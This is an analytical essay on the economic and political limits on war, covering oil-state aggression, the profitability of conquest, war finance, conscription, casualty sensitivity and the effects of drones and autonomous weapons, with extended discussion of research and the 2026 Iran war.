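*Oil Prices and Interstate Conflict Behavior* (Hendrix, 2014) found this pattern in data on 153 countries from 1947 to 2001. Hendrix reported on the political science site Good Authority that exporters were 30 percent more likely to be in a dispute when oil was about $67 a barrel than when it was about $24. Above $77, they had significantly more disputes than other countries. Below $33, they seemed to have fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. The American Interest's *Do High Oil Prices Mean More International Conflict* (2018) quotes a related estimate that an $18.60 rise from the average price of $33.81 went with 13 percent more disputes.

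Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, reanalyzed data that Colgan and Jessica Weeks had used. High oil prices again coincided with more disputes involving petrostates, with the petrostates as initiators rather than targets. This makes it less likely that the disputes arise simply because expensive oil attracts invaders.

Hendrix suggests that high oil prices may also give exporters a kind of insurance. The more the world needs a country's oil, the more other powers want to keep that country stable, so its leaders may expect mild punishment for threatening others. This would be a form of moral hazard, and it could occur without any change in how much the government needs its citizens.

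War can also raise the price of oil, which would reverse cause and effect. Hendrix thinks this does not explain his results, though he calls his evidence circumstantial. Between 1947 and 2001, the inflation-adjusted price of oil reached his $77 threshold only around 1980, when Iraq invaded Iran, so his finding about very high prices may depend heavily on the same war as Colgan's.

Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found instead that petrostates start fewer disputes when oil prices are high. They estimated that a petrostate started 0.025 disputes per year when the price was one standard deviation below average and 0.012 when it was one standard deviation above. Low prices also made petrostates more likely to start disputes with each other. A government short of money may fight over a shrinking market, try to look strong or want to distract an unhappy public.

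Iraq's two invasions illustrate both arguments. It attacked Iran in 1980, when oil was expensive and its treasury was full, and Kuwait in 1990, when oil was cheap, its war debts were heavy and it accused Kuwait of keeping prices low by pumping too much. A leader who does not depend on taxpayers may still need large sums to keep soldiers, police and public employees loyal, and may become dangerous when that money runs short. Since the two sets of results conflict, the evidence on oil prices does not clearly support the view that more money from outside the tax system leads to more aggression.

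### States that live on land and states that live on production

Oil states and industrial economies differ both in how much they need taxpayers and in what they could gain from a war. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019) argue in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* that the less a state relies on land rents, the less it wants territory and the more it wants access to distant markets. Land rents are income from controlling land, including what grows on it or lies beneath it.

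A king whose income comes from harvests can increase it by seizing the next valley, but a country that makes cars gains more if the people in that valley are free and rich enough to buy them. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to explain why conquest for profit has declined and why some states still have strong economic reasons to attempt it.

Production-oriented states can still be violent. Britain was the world's leading industrial power when it attacked China in 1839. Its main demands concerned trade, and the peace treaty opened five Chinese ports to trade, though Britain also took Hong Kong. In the 1930s, Germany and Japan had large industries but fought for farmland and raw materials, partly because their leaders feared that other countries would cut off their trade. Leaders may see conquest as worthwhile even when their state's economy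 makes it a poor investment.

Most of today's rich industrial countries are also democracies, and many are allies of the United States, so their lack of interest in territory has several possible causes. Research on oil states has the same problem, because a typical petrostate both needs few taxpayers and depends on land rents. Either fact could explain an attack on an oil-rich neighbor.

Some governments have one of these features without the other. A state that lived on the returns from a sovereign wealth fund would need few taxpayers but would gain little from conquering another province. A poor farming country that taxes its peasants might want land badly and still depend on them for revenue and soldiers.

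### When seizing an oil field pays

Oil looks like an ideal prize because it stays where it is and takes few workers to extract. The idea that states fight over it returned to the news in 2026, after the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and joined Israel in attacking Iran. Jacobin's *The Iraq War Was Not About Oil* (2026) argues that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 mainly to project American power, rather than for oil.

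Clear cases of conquest for oil are rare. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait comes closest, but Colgan points out that many powerful countries could take oil from weaker ones and don't. He thinks Iraq's own oil may have mattered as much as Kuwait's, because it had already freed Saddam Hussein from people who might have punished him for a risky invasion.

Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. Their answer depends on the conqueror's own productivity, which affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways. One effect of higher productivity is a higher opportunity cost, which is what a country gives up by using its resources for conquest instead of something else.

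Suppose an oil province would yield $10 billion a year, and holding it would take 100,000 people. In a country where the average worker produces $10,000 a year, sending them abroad costs $1 billion a year in lost output, so the conqueror gains $9 billion a year. In a country where the average worker produces $150,000, the loss is $15 billion, and the conqueror is $5 billion a year worse off. Better equipment might let the richer country hold the province with fewer people, but it would profit only if it needed fewer than about 67,000. The example leaves out weapons, casualties and the cost of the invasion, all of which make conquest less attractive.

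The losing side can also destroy the resources that made the territory valuable. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait as a US-led coalition drove them out in 1991.

### Whether an occupier can profit from other people's work

A modern economy is worth far more than most oil fields, but much of its value depends on people continuing to do their jobs. Many scholars believed that nationalism had made such economies unprofitable to conquer, because the inhabitants would strike, sabotage machines and support guerrillas. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that conquest can still be profitable if the occupier is ruthless enough.

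Liberman argues that rich countries have more to take, and that an occupier can make their people choose between working and starving because most of them do not grow their own food. He adds that computers and cameras can help rebels organize but also help the police find them.

Liberman studied five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe. He concluded that most were profitable for the occupier. The exceptions were Belgium and the first months in the Ruhr, where German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate with French and Belgian troops. He blamed both failures on the occupiers not being ruthless enough.

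Liberman's definition of profit leaves out the cost of the war, foreign sanctions and the strategic value of the territory. He accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once the costs of fighting and the reactions of other states are included.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubted even the narrower claim, because Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to occupy and exploit, and those may be the ones least inclined to resist. The Nazis took a lot from France, which fell in six weeks, but they might have found Britain much harder to exploit, for the same reasons that they failed to conquer it.

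The Soviet case is the most recent of the five and, Brooks argues, the weakest. A study by the research organization RAND estimated that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of the country's gross national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that spending, or almost 2 percent of national product. In 1988, a report that subsidies to the region were running at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman had already argued that the East Europeans spent more than this on armies that served Moscow. But Soviet troops had crushed uprisings in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the loyalty of those countries' soldiers was doubtful.

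Brooks argued that an occupier would struggle to profit from an economy based on knowledge even if nobody resisted. Soldiers can ship grain or simple machines home, but advanced machines are worth less without the people trained to run them, and the most skilled people are often the best able to leave. It is also much harder for a guard to tell whether an engineer is solving a problem than whether a miner is digging. Closer supervision tends to discourage the new ideas these economies depend on.

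Investors also have little reason to trust a conqueror. They will hesitate to finance risky inventions if the occupier may confiscate the profits. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, they found that the money had already left electronically.

Production has also spread across borders. An invader who captures a factory that makes car transmissions still needs engines and body panels from elsewhere, and foreign firms will look for a supplier outside the war zone. Countries can also invest in each other's industries, which gives them some of the benefits of ownership without invading.

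Brooks built this case mostly by deduction and did not consider any single argument decisive. No recent conqueror has taken over a highly advanced economy, perhaps because governments share his view or because nuclear weapons and alliances have deterred them. Liberman's evidence suggests that a sufficiently cruel occupier can force people to do basic labor, but it gives much less reason to think the occupier can make them invent things.

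### If production needed few workers

Many of these obstacles exist because the occupier needs other people's skill and effort. If machines did most of the work, conquest could become more profitable, though some obstacles would remain.

| Obstacle for an occupier | If production needed few workers |
|---|---|
| Skilled people leave | Matters less, apart from the few who run the system |
| Workers hide how hard they are trying | Mostly disappears |
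| Supervision discourages new ideas | Disappears only if machines also do the research |
| Parts come from many countries | Remains |
| Foreign investors and buyers stay away | Remains |
| Defenders destroy or disable the prize | Remains, and may become easier |

An occupier could run an automated factory, like an oil field, with a small staff of its own. But the factory's former owners might lock the software from abroad, much as Kuwait's bankers moved their deposits. They could also refuse to supply spare parts. And a missile could destroy in minutes a factory that would take years to rebuild, whereas an oil deposit survives a fire at the well.

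Automation in the conqueror's own economy could matter as much. In the earlier example, the rich country loses money because the 100,000 people it sends abroad would each have produced $150,000 at home. If machines produced most of the country's wealth and those people would have added only $10,000 each, the occupation would cost $1 billion in lost output and bring a profit of $9 billion. A very rich country could then have the same incentive to conquer as a poor one.

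In the first example of Jackson and Morelli's model, the winner takes 30 percent of the loser's wealth, and a leader wants war only if their political bias is above 1.67. That threshold would be 3 if the winner could take only 10 percent, and 1.33 if the winner could take 60 percent. Being able to take more would therefore lead some leaders who would once have rejected conquest to favor it.

Payments would also become less reliable as a way to keep the peace. In the same example, a leader with a bias of 2 would settle for 2.5 percent of an unbiased neighbor's wealth. If the winner could take 60 percent, that leader would demand 10 percent, the most the neighbor would pay. Above 60 percent, the two would fight. Two unbiased leaders would still stay at peace, however much the winner could take.

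The people of a conquered country would have more to fear. Even Liberman's ruthless occupiers had to keep enough workers alive to run the mines and factories. An occupier that wanted only the land, the power plants and the machines could drive everyone out, as the United States did in the 1830s when it forced the Cherokee and other nations from the Southeast to make room for settlers. People who expected that treatment would have little reason to surrender, which would make the country harder to conquer.

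## War taxes, conscription and casualties as limits on war

Oil states can tax their people very little. Governments that do rely on taxes can still spare people most of the burden of a war by borrowing, hiring volunteers or buying weapons that keep soldiers out of danger. If Kant was right that the burden makes citizens cautious, any of these should make a war easier to start and continue.

### Paying for war with taxes or debt

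*Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) used survey experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare public support for wars funded by taxes and by debt. Taxes reduced support by around 15 percent, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*. Support fell in both countries, across party lines and types of conflict. A drop that large could turn a modest majority for a war into a minority.

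Borrowing does not make a war cheaper, since governments must repay debt with interest, but it shifts the cost from current taxpayers to later ones. A tax's effect on support for the war might be smaller outside a survey, since many voters do not know how their government is paying for it. The effect might also be larger, because a tax that people pay every month for years may bother them more than one they read about in a questionnaire.

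The United States used to tax heavily for its wars. During the Second World War, the number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and Congress raised taxes again for Korea. President Johnson put off requesting a Vietnam war tax until 1967, and Congress passed one the next year. In the 2000s, the government cut taxes and borrowed the entire cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed*.

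In her book *Taxing Wars* (2018), Kreps argues that this change freed leaders from a constraint and so made American wars longer and more expensive. The timing fits, but other things changed too. The draft ended in 1973, and the United States has since fought long campaigns against insurgents, who are hard to defeat however a war is funded. Vietnam was also a very long war, despite having a draft and, eventually, a war tax.

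Politicians borrow partly because voters leave them few alternatives. The Daily Signal's *The Evolution of War Funding* describes what Kreps calls the "impossible trinity": a government at war needs more money for defense, but the public thinks it already pays enough tax and wants to keep its welfare benefits. In 2009 David Obey, who chaired the House committee in charge of spending, proposed a surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan. His party's leaders did not take it up.

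In *Political Parties at War*, a study of American war finance from 1789 to 2010, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) found that the choice between taxes and other sources of money depended on which party was in power. War taxes often outlast the war and take more from some groups than others, so each party considers what its own voters would have to pay.

In *How States Pay for Wars* (2016), Rosella Cappella Zielinski compares several countries and argues that governments are more likely to fund a war with taxes when the public supports it, when leaders fear inflation and when the state has officials capable of collecting the money. Harry Truman, who worried about inflation, paid for much of the Korean War with taxes. If governments tax mainly for popular wars, a simple comparison of past wars could make taxes look harmless to public support, or even helpful. Experiments avoid this problem because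 the researchers decide who hears about a tax.

### The draft and public opinion

A draft could lower support for war by putting more families at risk, or raise it by convincing people that the war is important. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Horowitz and Levendusky tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. The National Interest's *Public Cares More about Policies that Impose Costs or Confer Benefits* (2011) quotes their conclusion that conscription lowers mass support for war, an effect they found in several settings and traced to self-interest.

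In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of bringing back the draft reduced support among Democrats but not among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was smaller when they learned that a draft would spread the sacrifice more equally, so some of them were probably thinking about fairness as well as their own safety.

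In the Vietnam draft lottery of December 1969, officials drew birth dates at random to set the order in which they would call up young men. Men whose birthdays were drawn early were likely to be drafted, while those whose birthdays were drawn late were almost certainly safe. The two groups were otherwise alike, so later differences in their politics probably came from the draft.

Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, in *Caught in the Draft* (2011), followed men who were high school seniors in 1965. Those with low draft lottery numbers, who were more likely to be called up, became more opposed to the Vietnam War and more likely to vote for Democrats, and some of the difference lasted for decades. Tiffany Davenport (2015) found that parents whose sons had low numbers were more likely to vote in 1972, especially in towns that had already lost someone in the war. The risk of the draft therefore changed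 people's behavior as well as their opinions, much as it did for members of Congress with draft-age sons.

### Whether conscript armies fight less

Research across countries does not clearly show that those with conscription start fewer wars, as they should if conscription turns people against war. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James found in 2003 that conscription was associated with more militarized disputes. Joseph Vasquez found in 2005 that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than democracies with volunteer armies, which suggests that leaders were more careful with conscripts' lives. The two findings are compatible, because a government might enter more disputes but avoid the bloodiest ways of fighting them. Other researchers have not found Vasquez's pattern or have found the reverse.

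Choi and James reported in 2008 that war was less likely between two countries that both used conscription. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, argues that this finding does not support the idea that citizens restrain their leaders. If they did, a country with conscription would be more cautious toward every opponent, including those with volunteer armies. Two conscript states may instead avoid war because each can see that the other is prepared for a long fight.

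Margulies also points out that a draft may affect few people. Denmark conscripts only about 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. More than 11 million Americans of draft age served in the armed forces between August 1964 and March 1973, but only about a fifth were draftees. More than 57 percent of draft-eligible men avoided service legally, often through exemptions that helped people with more political influence.

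He therefore measured the share of the population in uniform as well as whether a country had a draft. His data cover 177 states from 1816 to 2011. Conscription by itself had no clear effect on how often countries started disputes, but countries with a larger share of their people in uniform started more.

States with large conscript armies started fewer violent disputes than one model predicted for states with volunteer armies of the same size. But the difference appeared only when about 4 percent of the population was in uniform, and the average is below 1 percent. For the United States in 2011, with about half a percent in uniform, the model gives a 22 percent chance of starting a violent dispute in a year without a draft and 24.5 percent with one. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference means little.

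These results count against the claim that bringing back the draft would make a typical country more peaceful, but they do not prove that conscription fails to restrain leaders. Israel and North Korea have very large armies because they expect to fight, and both start far more disputes than the average country. They might start even more if fewer of their citizens had to serve. Tilly's history raises the same difficulty. Margulies controlled for recent wars, alliances and the number of neighbors, but he accepts that these controls may not fully capture how threatened a country is.

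He found no more sign of restraint among democracies alone, where conscription was associated with a higher chance of starting a dispute. Leaders may be able to ignore public opinion about small uses of force, or the public may never hear about them. Most of the disputes in his data were minor, so his results are weaker evidence about large wars, in which a government would have to send many conscripts to the front.

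### Conscription as cheap manpower

Conscription can also make war easier by letting a government pay soldiers less than volunteers would demand. Suppose a government needs 100,000 soldiers and would have to pay each $60,000 a year to attract volunteers, or $6 billion a year in total. If it drafts them and pays each $15,000, it spends only $1.5 billion. The other $4.5 billion is still a cost of the war, but the conscripts bear it by working for less than they would have accepted.

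Conscription saves a government money, so it should help one that can ignore what conscripts and their families think, as a dictator with a loyal police force may be able to. It should restrain a government that has to worry about their opinion, such as an elected one, because drafting people loses votes.

Warren reaches a similar conclusion in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, using a mathematical model in which citizens differ in what they would gain from a war and what they would lose by serving. In the model, a pure draft leads to more war than a volunteer army if a government needs only weak support to start a war, and to less if it needs strong support. This may help explain why studies that combine democracies and dictatorships find no consistent effect, although it does not explain why Margulies found no restraint among democracies alone.

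### How deaths affect support

John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) compared polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars. Support for both fell in much the same way, even though Vietnam had far larger protests and more television coverage. Mueller found that support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties, including the wounded, grew tenfold.

Under this rule, early losses reduce support the most. A rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties lowers support by 15 points, while adding the same 900 casualties to 10,000 would lower it by only about half a point. People who are easily put off turn against the war early, and those who still support it are harder to discourage. A government that keeps its losses very low could therefore keep most of its initial support.

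Casualties also rise steadily as a war goes on, so Mueller's pattern might partly reflect people tiring of the war or losing hope of winning. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued in *Success Matters* (2005) that the public can tolerate many deaths if it expects to win. Using polls on the Iraq war, they found that people's willingness to accept American deaths depended on whether they thought the war was right and, above all, whether they thought it would succeed.

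This fits the Second World War, in which more than 400,000 Americans died without public support collapsing. But people who support a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, may also tell pollsters that it is going well. If so, expecting success is partly a result of supporting the war.

The public could restrain war under either view. Mueller expects people to resist a war as deaths mount, while Gelpi and his co-authors expect them to resist when the war seems to be failing. Resistance that depends on failure may not protect a weak country that a strong one can easily defeat. Leaders can also influence beliefs about success more easily than they can hide a large number of deaths.

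People can only react to deaths they hear about. *Losing on the Home Front*, by Thiemo Fetzer and colleagues, studied countries that sent troops to Afghanistan. Casualties led to more news coverage of the war and more public demand for withdrawal. When soldiers died around the time of a major sporting event, there was less coverage afterward and the effect on opinion was much weaker. The timing of sporting events has nothing to do with how the war is going, so this is good evidence that casualties affect opinion partly through news coverage.

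### Why voters might prefer an expensive war

Voters may also favor a war because other people pay for it. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley argues that democracies become more willing to use force when they can fight with expensive equipment instead of their own citizens' labor. Rich people pay most of the taxes that buy the equipment, but everyone shares the benefits, so a voter with an average or below-average income pays less than an equal share of the cost of military power.

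Suppose a country has five voters and a war would cost 50. Winning is certain and worth 6 to each voter, or 30 altogether, so the country as a whole would lose by fighting. The government can pay with a 10 percent income tax, or it can require everyone to serve for an equal time, at a cost of 10 each.

| Voter's income | Gain from the war | Cost if paid by tax | Cost if all serve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
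| 20 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 30 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 70 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 340 | 6 | 34 | 10 |

In a country of five voters, all vote against a war if everyone must serve, but if a tax pays for it, the three poorest outvote the other two and the country fights. The middle voter then gets 20 percent of the gains and pays 8 percent of the costs, a political bias of 2.5 in Jackson and Morelli's terms. Greater inequality widens the gap between those shares.

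Caverley uses this to explain why democracies fight small wars that seem unwise and fight them inefficiently. In Vietnam, the United States relied heavily on bombing and artillery, although many experts thought patrols among the population would work better against guerrillas. Most accounts blame the army's habits, but Caverley argues that the Johnson administration knew about the alternative and chose firepower because voters preferred spending money to losing soldiers.

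Caverley's argument is hard to test, because a country with plenty of money and expensive labor would buy a lot of equipment even if voters had no say. It also assumes that people have some idea who pays for wars. Flores-Macías and Kreps's results suggest that many people dislike war taxes, but they do not contradict Caverley if people imagine paying the tax themselves. Debt might further reduce current voters' share of the cost, since some of the people who will repay it cannot yet vote.

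If Caverley is right, a democracy can become more warlike while its government depends on voters as much as ever. Voters restrain leaders from wars that would burden voters, but they may encourage wars that mainly burden the rich, future taxpayers or foreigners.

### Russia pays for volunteers

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 mainly with professional soldiers, and most families saw the war only on television. In September, after heavy losses, Vladimir Putin ordered the mobilization of 300,000 reservists. Hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and protests broke out in many cities. Putin's approval rating fell from 83 to 77 percent in a month, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster.

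The government announced the end of the call-up in October, and over the next two years it filled the ranks mostly by paying people. In July 2024, Putin raised the federal signing bonus from 195,000 to 400,000 rubles, and Moscow's city government began offering another 1.9 million, almost two years of average Russian pay. The defense minister, Andrei Belousov, said about 427,000 people signed contracts in 2024. Many came from poorer regions, and tens of thousands of others had come from prisons.

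With these recruits, Russia sustained losses that Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated at more than a million killed or wounded by June 2025. Putin's approval had recovered by then, and most Russians still told Levada that they supported the army's actions, although some may have been afraid to answer honestly.

A volunteer's family may see his death as the result of a choice, whereas a mobilized man's family did not choose the risk. The state also pays the volunteer's family at least 5 million rubles. The payments moved the risk to people who would accept it for money, without making the war less deadly. This fits the view that governments fear compulsory service more than deaths, though the approval rating might have recovered anyway as people got used to the war.

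The government still had to find the money, and oil and gas revenue covered only part of it. In 2026 Russia raised its value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent, which its finance ministry said would mainly fund defense and security. This shifted the burden from families with men of fighting age to all consumers, who may accept a small rise in prices more readily than a call-up.

### The 2026 war in Iran

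On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The Trump administration launched the war without Congress but later needed Congress to fund it (WTOP News, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*, 2026).

The Iran war put little direct burden on most Americans. By late October the Pentagon had counted 23 American deaths, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 wounded (Frank 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). The Pentagon estimated its spending at over $47 billion (Stewart 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*), or roughly $140 for each American.

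American approval of the Iran war was below 40 percent from the first strikes, unlike in the opening months of other recent wars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*. Caverley's theory would suggest a fairly popular war, since the United States fought largely from the air and lost few people. The opposition existed before there were many American casualties, so casualties cannot explain it.

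Fuel prices probably made it worse. The fighting largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil, and gasoline became more expensive. Jalonick (2026), in *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, quotes a Democratic senator who listed rising costs alongside American deaths as reasons to hold people accountable. Higher fuel prices work rather like a war tax, except that Congress does not have to approve them and the government cannot easily postpone them by borrowing.

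The way the Pentagon counts casualties could also make losses less visible. Turse (2026), in *The Pentagon Found a New Way to Undercount U.S. Casualties in Iran*, reported that the Pentagon has listed casualties since July 7 separately from those of the war's first months. Someone who looked up only the first campaign, Operation Epic Fury, would find 15 of the 23 deaths and fewer than half of the wounded.

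Public opposition did not quickly end the war in Iran. The House voted to halt it in June, and the Senate did so for the first time later that month. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, then had a private briefing at the White House and changed his vote when the Senate voted again. The House passed another resolution in July by 214 to 208, but the Senate rejected one in September by 49 to 50, according to PBS News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

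Jalonick describes such votes as largely symbolic, and most Republicans stood by the president. In July, about six in ten Republicans still thought the war had been worth fighting. A Republican legislator who opposed the war risked angering primary voters, even if most of the country opposed it too. In selectorate theory's terms, Trump had kept most of his winning coalition despite losing the support of much of the public.

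Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, partly because of the Iran war, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). A poll taken just after the election found that 71 percent of Americans wanted the new Congress to pass a law ending the war (Lange, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, 2026). By then, 51 percent of Republicans agreed (DeCamp, *Poll*, 2026). But Democrats still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto (Anderson, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026). The Constitution also bars Trump from running again, so voters could punish his party but could not vote him out.

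Congress has more leverage over a war through funding than through laws ordering the president to stop fighting, because he can veto such a law but cannot use a veto to obtain money that Congress has declined to provide. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion, nearly $70 billion of it for the Iran war, according to DeCamp's *Trump Asks Congress for Additional $87.6 Billion, Mainly for Iran War* (2026).

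By early December, leaders of both parties were discussing a deal to give the Pentagon tens of billions of dollars in exchange for limits on operations in Iran, according to Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026). Trump had said the campaign's funding would last until about the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran*). A president who could fund the war without Congress would have had much less reason to negotiate.

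## What happens when machines replace soldiers

A government can also spare its people the burden of war by sending machines to fight. When a drone bombs a militant camp, the attacker risks almost nothing, because its own people are far away and the militants have no air force. By contrast, in a war between two great powers, drones might save many soldiers but would do much less to protect cities, ports and power stations. Machines could therefore make a government more willing to launch a small strike but no more willing to fight a major war. They may also change how it responds when an enemy shoots down one of its aircraft.

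### What cheap fighting reveals

Gartzke starts from private information, one of Fearon's explanations for war. Fighting gives each side evidence of the other's capability (what its forces can do) and resolve (how much it is willing to suffer to get its way). Most wars end before either side is helpless, when both can see how the rest of the war would go.

Gartzke illustrates the difference with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*. Two planets fight their wars by computer simulation, and the citizens the computer counts as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet could endure, but not which had the better weapons. A war between robots would show which side had the better weapons, but a government that has lost only robots has not shown that it would accept worse losses. It may have joined the war only because it could send machines instead of soldiers.

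Cheaper fighting could last longer. For example, two governments might dispute an island that one of them values at either 100 or 20, and its rival cannot tell which. If fighting costs 30 a month, a government that values the island at 20 would not fight for even one month, so the rival soon learns the answer. If machines cut the cost to 5 a month, that government could bluff for four months before spending as much as the island is worth to it, and the rival might have to fight into a fifth month to be sure. The cheaper war may save little, because a government can prove its resolve only by losing more than a bluffer would.

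Gartzke therefore expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive. Leaders who risk few of their own people need less political support to use force, and they can use it in places they would once have thought not worth a soldier's life. Rivals might trade small attacks by drone, missile and computer almost continuously. He worries that one of these skirmishes could grow into a larger war as each side dares the other to back down.

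He also expects automation to prevent some fighting, because a weak government that is sure to lose to a robot army has good reason to make concessions before the fighting starts. Losing robots can still show resolve if they are expensive enough. His argument is therefore strongest when the machines are cheap compared with what the two sides are fighting over.

No army has yet fought a war without people, so the nearest evidence comes from air campaigns in which the attacker lost few lives. In 1991, weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, and the US-led coalition had to send in ground troops. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that air power failed again in Iran, even with help from AI.

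Kosovo is a counterexample. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces. But by then NATO governments were also discussing a ground invasion and Russia had stopped backing him, so the bombing alone may not have been enough.

### Why violence may move toward civilians

In 1993 Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and President Clinton soon announced that US forces would leave. Shooting down 18 drones would hardly have had the same effect. Gartzke argues that when a weaker side cannot reach enemy soldiers, it must give up or attack people elsewhere, such as political leaders, supply workers, allies or ordinary civilians. He therefore expects more terrorism.

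He reaches a similar conclusion about a war between two robot armies. After one army destroys the other, the losing government still controls its country. It can refuse the winner's terms and build more robots. To get more than minor concessions, the winner would have to wreck the loser's factories, occupy its territory or hurt its people.

Gartzke's main precedent is the Second World War. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. They hoped to hit military targets, but their crews seldom could, and both countries ended up bombing cities. Gartzke thinks more accurate weapons would not remove the temptation to bomb cities, because destroying equipment often fails to make a determined enemy surrender. He notes that Japan fought on after losing most of its military power and industry, and he credits its surrender to the atomic bombs. Historians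 still dispute this, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week.

The war in Ukraine suggests that machines may endanger civilians for a different reason than Gartzke's, because cheap drones make civilians easier to reach. Russia has sent drones against Ukrainian cities night after night, and in 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians. Gartzke's mechanism cannot explain these attacks, since Russia still had hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers to target on the battlefield.

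Gartzke predicts more broadly that "costless war for one or both sides will tend not to remain costless." The 2026 war in Iran fits this prediction fairly well. Few Americans died, but millions of people far from the fighting paid more for fuel.

If automation moves the danger from soldiers to civilians, a government that depends on its citizens still has reason to be careful. A government that does not need them could tolerate attacks on them more easily, so it would have a cheap army and less to fear from the enemy's most likely response.

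Gartzke also thinks robots could make it practical to occupy other countries again. He argues that European colonialism ended partly because controlling a population takes so many people, and bombers and submarines are poor at crowd control. Cheap ground robots could do much of the patrolling. In the earlier example, a rich country lost $15 billion a year in output by sending 100,000 people to hold an oil province worth $10 billion a year. If robots cut the number of people to 20,000, the lost output would fall to $3 billion, and the occupier would gain $7 billion a year, less the cost of the robots.

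### Starting a small strike

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) argues that drones could make voters more willing to support military force because they keep the pilot safe and can watch a target for hours before firing, which helps to spare bystanders. With older weapons, militaries usually had to choose between protecting pilots and sparing bystanders, since a pilot who flew low to aim better was easier to shoot down. Walsh and Schulzke contrast drones with nuclear weapons, which may have prevented wars by making them far more destructive.

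Walsh and Schulzke tested American opinion in a series of survey experiments run by the polling company YouGov. The experiments dealt with factors including military casualties, the purpose of the mission and harm to civilians. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones have important but nuanced effects on support for using force.

Public support for drone strikes is hard to interpret because people may have several reasons for it at once. They may want to protect their own soldiers, but they may also expect fewer civilian deaths or a better chance of success. Only the first reason concerns the burden of war on a country's own people. Someone may also prefer a drone strike to a ground raid without wanting either, so a preference for drones does not prove that drones increase the demand for war.

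In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested whether drones make people readier to start a military operation during a crisis. He ran survey experiments on the public and on military personnel, as well as wargames in which military participants decided what forces to send. The results supported his prediction that governments with drones will start operations more often. He thinks this is mainly because leaders no longer have to fear the political consequences of losing their own people.

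American presidents have also cited the safety of their forces to argue that they did not need approval from Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end US involvement in "hostilities" within about 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because they involved no American ground troops or casualties. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on alleged drug boats, saying that drones carried out most of the strikes and that the people on the boats could not endanger American personnel.

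Many lawyers rejected both arguments, but Congress did not stop either campaign. In these cases, the low risk to Americans weakened a legal limit on the president as well as a political one. But both campaigns were against much weaker opponents, and such arguments would be much harder to make about a war against an enemy that could hit back.

### Whether people object to machines that choose targets

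A person still decides when a remotely piloted drone fires. An army that wanted to replace most of its soldiers would probably need autonomous weapons, because it would otherwise need a pilot for nearly every machine. Voters might resist autonomous weapons. In earlier surveys, about 55 percent of Americans opposed them, as did about 61 percent of people across a larger group of countries.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) suggests that much of this opposition could disappear. In its survey experiment, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for an attack on insurgents. Most initially preferred the remote-controlled drone, but opinion moved quickly toward the autonomous one when people were told it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that commanders would take responsibility for mistakes had no clear effect.

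Other people object on principle. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction was common among Americans but that opponents of autonomous weapons had varied reasons. Some attitudes depended on results, especially how well the weapons protected civilians. Better technology could win over people with those attitudes, but probably not people who think a machine should never decide to kill.

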